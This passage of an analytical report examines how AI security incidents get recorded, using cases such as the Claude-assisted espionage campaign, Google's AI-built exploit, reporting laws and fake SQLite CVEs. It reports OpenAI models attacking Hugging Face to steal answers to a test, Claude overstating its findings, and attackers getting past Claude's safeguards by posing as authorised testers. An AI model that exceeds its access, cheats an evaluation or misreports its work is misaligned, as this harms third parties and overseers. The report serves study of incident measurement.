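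Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In 950 of these (50%), no company involved had disclosed the incident's type of risk before or after. In 845, a company had disclosed it both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand.

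The filings covered 67% of system failures, a group that includes attacks on AI systems, but only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. The researchers think the gap exists because companies disclose what may cost them money, though the study had no data on those costs.

A company's filing may warn of a risk without disclosing a related incident. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's support chatbot to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned of prompt injection in its January filing, and its next filing changed the wording but added nothing about this type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

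A count of companies' warnings about AI risks would also be a poor measure of attacks. At the end of 2022, only one company disclosed a risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% of companies did. But only 6% of companies' first disclosures of any type of AI risk came after the company had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year. Most companies were probably responding to the arrival of ChatGPT and the attention that followed.

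The matching is lenient because a general sentence such as "AI algorithms may be flawed" can count as covering a specific failure, so the true coverage is probably lower than 50%. On a sample of 100 incidents, the language model's labels agreed closely with a person's (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The sample is a bigger problem because the incidents come from databases that depend on press reports and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Private companies are missing altogether, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent. The study also reveals much more about faulty products than about attacks, because malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those compared with filings. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious-use incidents,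 the records named no company that had supplied or deployed the AI.

### McGregor's case for starting with security

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, tries to explain why companies and governments have not built incident collections. Companies understand their failures best, but a written record of harm can be used against them in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn these incidents into engineering requirements.

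Collecting data on harmful products is politically difficult for governments because it could increase the liabilities of powerful companies, and no government has a tradition of tracking harm from software in this way. The EU and California require some reports, but only for the most serious cases. But governments have decades of experience sharing security data, including through the CVE system, and companies broadly accept that this benefits them too. McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents and expand to other harms once they have the staff and procedures.

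The comparison with CVE numbers is imperfect because an incident usually has a victim, while a flaw may have harmed nobody. A company that has lost customers' data may be sued, just as the maker of a harmful product may be. McGregor also co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, which argued that attempts to adapt ordinary reporting to AI security were "doomed to fail". The two positions are compatible if governments borrow the institutions and legal practices of security reporting but write new rules for what an AI report should contain.

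Incident reporting that started with security would leave out most of what the AI Incident Database now holds, including much of the deepfake fraud that drives its total. That would help anyone trying to measure attacks, provided the reports covered incidents that never reached the press. McGregor also asks governments to label such collections as AI security-incident data, so that nobody mistakes them for a count of all the harm AI causes.

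## AI-assisted attacks known from a single company's report

The AI Incident Database's entry on the espionage campaign that used Claude Code relies on press stories that all go back to Anthropic's published account of the attackers' requests. Anthropic makes the Claude models and could see those requests. Other AI-assisted attacks also become public through one company's account, because only the company that runs the model, or one that investigates break-ins, has the evidence.

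### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities.

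The attackers connected Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out programming tasks, to ordinary hacking software. A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared an exploit. A person decided whether to go ahead. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers posed as employees of security companies running authorised tests. A search of the CVE catalogue would not turn up the campaign, because few companies accept jailbreaks like this one as vulnerabilities and Anthropic did not identify the flaws that Claude exploited.

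Anthropic had the requests themselves, so the attackers almost certainly used Claude, but how much of the work Claude did is less clear. Anthropic estimated 80–90%, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. It applied the figure to "tactical operations" in one place and to the whole campaign in another, without explaining how it counted either. A shorter web version with the same title originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the corrected speed proves only that software was sending the requests, not how many decisions Claude made and how many the attackers had programmed in advance.

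The count of successful intrusions also depends on Anthropic's checks. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so a count based only on its output could include failed break-ins. Anthropic wrote that it had validated the successful intrusions but did not describe how. In the press, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* stated that the attack was ultimately prevented, although Anthropic had reported successful intrusions and signs that the attackers passed their access on to other teams.

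### Criticism of Anthropic's evidence

CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic's report for lacking indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can look for in their own systems. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off the shelf. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had given no indicators and no hint of how it identified the attackers. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

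Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is consistent with Anthropic's own statement that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic's claim was that a model had operated those tools with little supervision. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, but publishing them would have settled only part of the dispute. A suspicious network address in a company's records can confirm an intrusion but can't show whether a person or Claude chose the commands. The logs Tentler asked for, which Anthropic has, could show that.

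Anthropic did not explain in its report why it left these details out. A commentary in SC Media suggested that victims may need to finish their investigations before making statements, and that governments coordinate carefully before publicly blaming anyone. These are good reasons for silence in the first weeks, but they weaken with time. Seven months later, Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) added in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but still named none of them. They had anonymised their wider dataset so that readers could not identify the attackers.

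### The zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI

On 11 May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes the exploit as a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. Several criminal groups had planned to use the script against many targets at once.

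| | Espionage campaign | Zero-day exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by | Anthropic | Google |
| Detected | Mid-September 2025 | Not stated |
| Disclosed | 13 November 2025 | 11 May 2026 |
| Targets | About 30 organisations, described by sector | Users of one administration tool |
| Success | "A handful" of intrusions | No confirmed use |
| Evidence of AI use | Requests to Claude | Features of the script |
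| Attribution | Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | "Prominent" cybercriminals |
| Withheld | Victims' names, start date, indicators of compromise, logs, basis for the attribution | Product, CVE number, criminals' names, dates of activity |

Google called the flaw a zero-day but did not report any successful attack, so the flaw may not qualify under the stricter definition, which requires attackers to have used it before a fix was available. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own mistakes had probably interfered with the attack. This difference could determine whether the AI Incident Database counts the case as a near harm. The OECD's press-based monitor also covers the case in *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day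 Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), but the entry's AI-generated summary omits Google's "may have" and describes the attack as "proactively detected and stopped".

Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they have released a patch. The flaw may well have a CVE record, but outsiders can't match it to Google's report. They could list the open-source administration tools that fixed a two-factor authentication flaw in early 2026, but not confirm which one Google meant. The record would probably describe an ordinary login flaw without mentioning AI. A researcher who added Google's case to a list of AI-discovered vulnerabilities taken from CVE records might therefore count the same flaw twice.

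Google did not say why it withheld the product's name. The omission may protect users who have not installed the patch, but it also keeps them from knowing that criminals had an exploit ready for their software.

### Inferring AI use from code

Google's evidence of AI use came from the script, because it did not believe the criminals had used its own Gemini models. The code had many tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that Google believed a model had made up. The score is probably the strongest evidence, because an unreported flaw has no official score and a criminal has little reason to invent one.

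From this, Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. The tool's developers had written an exception that contradicted their own two-factor check. Automated scanners tend to miss such errors because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. Google pointed out that language models can often spot them by comparing the code with what the developer seems to have intended, but a person who reads the code carefully can too.

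A criminal could find a flaw by hand, write a rough exploit and ask a model to tidy it up. The result might look just like the script Google described, and the flaw would wrongly enter a count of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. The count could just as easily omit a flaw that a model did find, if the criminal deleted the comments from the model's code or wrote the exploit without help.

Such errors can distort a count of AI-written scripts. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 exploit scripts, of which attackers wrote 100 with AI. A check based on style catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, so it flags 80 + 45 = 125 scripts, more than a third of them wrongly. If attackers then start deleting the comments and the check catches only 40% of the AI-written scripts, it flags 40 + 45 = 85. The count falls by about a third, although attackers use AI as much as before.

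Google's report also describes PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that contains more direct evidence of AI use than the style of its code. It includes a prompt for Gemini and code that sends the model a description of what is on the screen. This shows that the malware uses a model while it runs, but not whether a model helped to write it.

### Why these reports make a poor time series

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that the cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse." A method may therefore disappear from such reports as it becomes common. Anthropic wrote that attackers of every class it investigated had adopted the operating model of the 2025 campaign, but the number of published case studies would not show that growth.

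Attacks of very different sizes can each count as one case, as in the AI Incident Database. The espionage campaign had about 30 targets. In the September report, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. In another attack on a software provider, they took data from thousands of organisations.

Guru and colleagues provide something closer to a statistical series. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

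Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activities are becoming riskier. The second conclusion has some support beyond the scores. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network and automatically extracting data became more common, while requests to develop malware and other tools became less common. But they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, so a change in which accounts investigators describe in detail could also produce this rise. Suppose investigators document 200 serious accounts and 400 minor ones in the first half of the year, so 33% are serious. If they document another 200 serious accounts in the second half but have time for only 157 minor ones, the serious share rises to 56%, even though the number of serious attackers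 has not changed.

A high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. The score is the sum of three parts, so someone who develops working malware can score highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues chose this method to find misuse early, which makes sense for a company deciding what to investigate, but it makes the scores less useful for measuring harm.

They classified the attackers' techniques with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do during a break-in. The 2025 espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. It scored higher because it had Claude link the stages of an attack with little supervision, which ATT&CK had no entry for. A database that recorded only ATT&CK techniques would make the campaign look fairly ordinary.

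### Attacks that model providers cannot see

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. It thought its 2025 case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models, but it could not confirm this from its own records. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, so no provider receives the requests. If stricter safeguards drove attackers from Claude to open-weight models, Anthropic would detect less misuse even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

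Attackers can also hide among a provider's ordinary customers. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media using stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model, so the attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Google's May report describes other attackers who pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through relay services or tried to register accounts automatically. A person with 50 disposable accounts could appear in a provider's data as 50 attackers, while several people sharing one account could appear as one. The figures from Guru and colleagues have this problem because they treat each of the 832 accounts as a separate attacker.

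Google draws on more sources than a company that relies only on its own model's logs. Its September 2026 report used break-ins investigated by its Mandiant unit, its tracking of known attackers, and activity on its own platforms, according to CyberInsider. Google could therefore report an exploit apparently written with another company's model. But Mandiant investigates only some break-ins, and the victims must first notice that something is wrong.

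### Stronger evidence in late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the previous year's criticism. It includes indicators of compromise for several groups and, according to an Associated Press story published by WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts. Defenders can check these against their own records, although Anthropic still does not name most victims.

Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group, which it calls GTG-20006, had compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used this access to send malware to guests. Microsoft had already described the same method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions more than its account of what Claude did. Anthropic also linked the group to one that other researchers call Midnight Blizzard, so a database could list the same activity under three names and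 count it more than once.

Google's report of 16 November 2026 has more direct evidence of AI use than its May report. Investigators found an attack system, which Google calls exploit_agent, on an exposed server that criminals were using (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). It was connected to several language models, so Google did not have to infer AI use from the style of a script. The system compared popular web software before and after each security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The same server held data stolen from victims.

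Some of the models ran on the attackers' own equipment, where a provider could not have seen them. Google found them only because the attackers had left their server exposed. Riley also notes that such systems are easier to detect because they leave a noisy trail. Company reports may therefore overrepresent fully automated attacks compared with those in which the attacker quietly asks a model for advice.

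Google's attribution was more cautious than Anthropic's in 2025. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in their code but did not name a group or a state. Such comments are weak evidence on their own, because attackers can copy code or plant misleading comments.

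Google believed the November attack was the first that AI had carried out from start to finish without human involvement. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported what it called the first large-scale attack without *substantial* human involvement, though people had still approved the main steps. In September 2026, Anthropic described a criminal whose AI agents looked for flaws in live websites and exploited them without supervision. Google's September report had found no fully autonomous attacks, so the November attack may be only the first that Google saw.

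Company reports may soon have little reason to label attacks as "AI-assisted." John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity," according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If so, a count of AI-assisted attacks would be a count of all attacks, and a useful record would have to describe what the AI did in each one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published later that month, instead looks for the effects of AI in overall statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws.

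## The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the reporting laws passed since

In 2023 OpenAI had an intruder in its systems and chose to publish nothing about it. Anthropic and Google also decided for themselves what to publish about AI-assisted attacks.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the intrusion at a staff meeting in April 2023. According to Carrier Management (2024), they also told the board but did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

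The public learned of the intrusion on 4 July 2024 from The New York Times, whose article also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Times relied on two people who knew about the intrusion and spoke anonymously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI manager, had recently alluded to it on a podcast. After the intrusion, he had sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 but denied that his security concerns were the reason. This internal dispute may have helped the story get out, and a similar intrusion at a company whose staff said nothing might still be secret.

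According to the Times's sources, the executives stayed silent because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. The first reason matters legally because breach-notification laws in US states mostly cover personal data, but it has no bearing on the value of what the hacker did take. The belief about the hacker's identity is hard to assess, since no police force investigated and the article gives no evidence for it, and a private individual can also sell stolen designs to a government.

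Still, the executives' judgment was not unusual for the time. The Times noted that there was little evidence that the AI of 2024 posed a significant risk to national security. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

Most of the public records would have missed this intrusion even if OpenAI had announced it. The CVE catalogue lists flaws in products, and the Times did not report which flaw, if any, let the hacker in. The AI Incident Database covers incidents in which an AI system contributed to the harm, but the hacker took text from an office forum. The intrusion belongs in the history of AI security only because of what the hacker stole. It does not fit the usual meanings of "AI security", because it involved no known flaw in an AI system, no known use of AI by the attacker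 and no flaw that AI had found.

### How the choice of date changes a chart

The Times article appeared 14 to 18 months after the intrusion, depending on when in early 2023 the hacker got in. That is much longer than the median of 117 days that Allmendinger and colleagues found between a harm and its listing in a database.

A chart can place the intrusion in 2023, when it happened, or in 2024, when the public learned of it. Suppose attackers broke into AI companies ten other times in each of those years, and the public learned of each one in the year it happened.

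| How the chart places intrusions | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date of attack, drawn in January 2024 | 10 | not yet known | – |
| By date of attack, drawn in January 2025 | 11 | 10 | −9% |
| By date of disclosure | 10 | 11 | +10% |

The same 21 intrusions show a fall on one chart and a rise on the other, though both charts are accurate. The chart by date of attack is the better guide to what attackers did, but its latest years are always incomplete, so analysts must keep revising it. The chart by date of disclosure doesn't need this revision, but it shows when intrusions became public, so a newspaper investigation that uncovered five old intrusions would make the year of its publication look unusually bad.

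If OpenAI's employees had kept quiet, the intrusion would be missing from both charts, and no correction for late reports would restore it.

### What the reporting laws would have required

Several laws require companies to report some incidents to a government. Congress passed one, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. The others came after the intrusion at OpenAI. The EU AI Act appears twice in the table because its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, differ from those for the most capable general-purpose models.

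| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting in a product, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national response team and the EU agency ENISA | Suppliers must warn affected users | Reporting began on 11 September 2026 |
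| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or as few as two for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authorities | No routine publication | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | In force since August 2025 |
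| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A serious safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
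| US CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Anonymised quarterly summaries | Depends on CISA's final rule |

The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. It covers hardware and software on sale in the EU, and OpenAI does not sell its employees' forum. An incident inside a company can count if it threatens the security of a product, but the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its AI. If the hacker got in through a flaw in another company's messaging software, that supplier might have had to report the flaw once it knew about the attack. Its users would then have received a warning about the software, but the warning would not have had to mention OpenAI.

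The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would not have applied either, because the theft did not lead to any of the harms the Act lists. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The intrusion might have been reportable under the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, which OpenAI has signed, asks developers to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The hacker took descriptions of OpenAI's technology rather than a model, so a cautious company might have reported the theft and another might not have. The AI Office would have received any report in confidence, and the public would probably have learned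 nothing from it.

SB 53 sets a much higher bar. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used in training (more than 10^26 operations). OpenAI may not have had such a model in early 2023. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
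- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
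- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The 2023 intrusion fits none of these categories. Even the theft of an entire frontier model would fall under the first only if someone was hurt as a result. A company that fails to report a qualifying incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

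New York modelled its RAISE Act largely on California's law, and OpenAI's duty to report the 2023 intrusion would be much the same under both, because the hacker did not reach a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both with an Illinois law that also covers incident reporting.

CIRCIA is the most likely of these laws to have required a report, because it concerns attacks on companies rather than harm from AI. Under the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, a company in a critical sector must report a substantial loss of confidentiality in its systems. CISA later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026. OpenAI today is large enough to fall under the proposal if it counts as part of the information technology sector, though whether copied forum posts are a "substantial" loss is debatable. Had the rule applied in 2023, CISA would have learned of the intrusion that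 year, but the public would still have had to wait for the Times to report it, because reports to CISA would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

### An attack below California's threshold

An intrusion in July 2026 tested SB 53. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, wrote that a "malicious dataset" had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later, KQED reported, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. The models had been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them, and about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. A database editor who read only the first announcement could easily have attributed the attack to an outside criminal.

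At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public instead.

LawAI, which publishes legal analysis of AI policy, agrees that three of the four categories did not apply and doubts that the attack met every part of the remaining one, which covers deception. One difficulty is that the models were taking a test at the time, but the test measured hacking skill, so it may not count as an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception. The developer is usually the only party with enough evidence to settle such questions, and it also makes the initial decision about whether to report.

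After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise urges the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Confidential reports and public totals

Under SB 53, a developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Public records often lack these details. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES promises confidentiality to developers and members of the public who report an incident through the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

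A reporting law can make intrusions appear to rise even when the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose attackers break into AI companies 100 times in a year, the companies notice 60 of these intrusions, and newspapers report ten. A new law then makes the companies report 40 of them in confidence. Officials now know of at least 40 intrusions, but a chart based on newspaper reports still shows ten. If the regulator later publishes its total and analysts add it to the chart, the line jumps from ten to 40.

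In 2027, California will start publishing a yearly summary of the incidents its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous one. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the information will be anonymous and aggregated, outsiders may be unable to match it to incidents they know from the press, and could count the same event twice. A low total would also be easy to misread, because the summary could include no incidents for a period in which OpenAI's models attacked another company.

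Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that the US government usually learns about AI failures from the media (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Jeanmarie proposed a national database with mandatory reports of the most serious events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports of near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that broad requirements would burden companies and might not produce useful information. Thierer preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

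They also disagreed about lawsuits. Thierer thought that reports could expose companies to litigation, while Jeanmarie argued that taking part would give a company evidence that it had acted responsibly. Keeping reports secret would address Thierer's objection but make the database less useful to researchers and leave customers uninformed. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, pointed out that when companies hide a breach, the attackers are the only outsiders who know about it. Governments would face the same choice under McGregor's proposal that they begin with AI security incidents, because companies would be less candid in public reports.

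### Two accounts of the Cathedral intrusion

Public disclosure does not guarantee a complete account. In October 2026, The Washington Post described a draft report by Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, on how its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software from other suppliers. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disagreed with Cathedral about how serious it was. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarise both accounts.

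| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Less than 12 hours | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came before |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with business contacts and basic user account records |
| What they did not reach | – | Claude users' conversations, source code and model weights |
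| Discovery | Cathedral notified Anthropic | Monitoring had already flagged some of the activity |

Most of these statements can be true together. The twelve hours may count only from when the agents turned to the outside suppliers' software, and a personnel system may well contain salaries and job offers. Readers of an incident database would see a quick and alarming break-in if it recorded only Cathedral's account, or a contained test if it recorded only Anthropic's.

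Both companies also have an interest in how the incident is described. Cathedral sells AI-driven security, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The companies' statements don't resolve their disagreement about which files the agents opened, but an independent investigator with access to the logs could resolve it.

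The case is also hard to classify. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws, which suggests a test. But Anthropic accused the start-up of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, which makes the case more like an unauthorised intrusion. Bieringer and colleagues' definition of an AI security incident would include it either way, because it covers attacks by testers. The AI Incident Database would probably class it as an issue, if it listed the case at all. The flaws in the business software might receive CVE numbers and enter a list of AI-discovered vulnerabilities without any link to the intrusion.

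The dispute about the rules could affect whether the software's suppliers are legally required to report the flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith testing from mandatory reporting, so the suppliers might have to decide whether Cathedral's agents were testing or attacking.

The dates needed to measure how quickly either company acted are not public. Anthropic said it cut off Cathedral's access "the same day", but neither Yildirim nor Tangermann reports when the agents got in. A chart would have to use 26 October, the date of the Post's article.

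### Cryptographic weaknesses without names

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

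The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government revealed whether the findings merely weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely. Without these details, people online speculated that widely used methods such as RSA had failed and that banks were days or weeks from exposure.

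There is a good case for withholding the names of the weak algorithms. Naming them would show attackers where to look, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The advice to administrators is also the same whichever algorithms are affected, because the post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. But without the names, outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, and administrators who can replace only some of their systems this year don't know which to replace.

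These AI-discovered vulnerabilities are unusually important, but they cannot have an informative CVE record for now. An algorithm can receive a CVE number, as MD5 did, but a finished record must name what is affected.

The findings are also hard to count, because the two companies did not say in their joint statement whether they found the same weaknesses. A database could therefore list one discovery or several. Anthropic had also recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. According to Johnson, these papers report theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which the National Security Agency still plans to use. According to the joint statement, that work is unrelated to the secret findings. Someone counting from headlines in the first week of December could easily merge the two and conclude that the new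 standards were the ones at risk.

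## False entries in vulnerability databases, research and the news

The cryptographic weaknesses are real but have no useful public record. Some detailed public records describe flaws and attacks that were not real, and other organisations often copied these records before anyone corrected them.

### Invented flaws in SQLite

In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub account published 55 security advisories. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine built into phones, browsers and many other products. The rest concerned libraw and ESP32-audioI2S, software libraries for photographs and audio. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a report for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the 55 were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug but had unverified CVE details.

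JFrog tested six of the SQLite entries in detail. Its researchers compared each description with SQLite's source code, built the versions said to be vulnerable, and ran the sample attacks alongside a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks caused one, and the descriptions did not match the code:

- One entry blamed a function that SQLite's developers did not add until mid-2025. The supposedly vulnerable version, 3.41.0, does not contain it.
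- Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines.
- A third described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the file in question did not change in that version.

This is strong evidence that the six flaws do not exist. The evidence that AI invented them is weaker, because JFrog relied partly on an AI-text detector, which can make mistakes. Invented functions are a typical error of language models, but a person could make them up too. Berger also gives no detailed results for the other 49 advisories.

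MITRE had assigned the CVE numbers. According to Berger, anyone can propose a flaw and a severity score through MITRE's public form, which has no real identity check. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote that MITRE never contacted the project. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Coopersmith (2026) explained that organisations that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code mostly trust the submitter, because they often lack the money, software or details to reproduce a flaw. The NVD's staff could no longer examine every record, and no later step required anyone to reproduce the flaw.

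At least one organisation spotted a fake early. On 28 July, the Linux distribution Fedora received a bug report about one of the entries (Nair, 2026, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*) and closed it as "not a bug" within five hours. But this decision affected only Fedora's own bug tracker.

SQLite could gain more control over reports about its code by becoming a CNA. When a forum user suggested this, Hipp replied that the process looked too bureaucratic. Small projects already face a growing volume of AI-written reports, and becoming a CNA would add to their work.

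### How one invented flaw scored 10 out of 10

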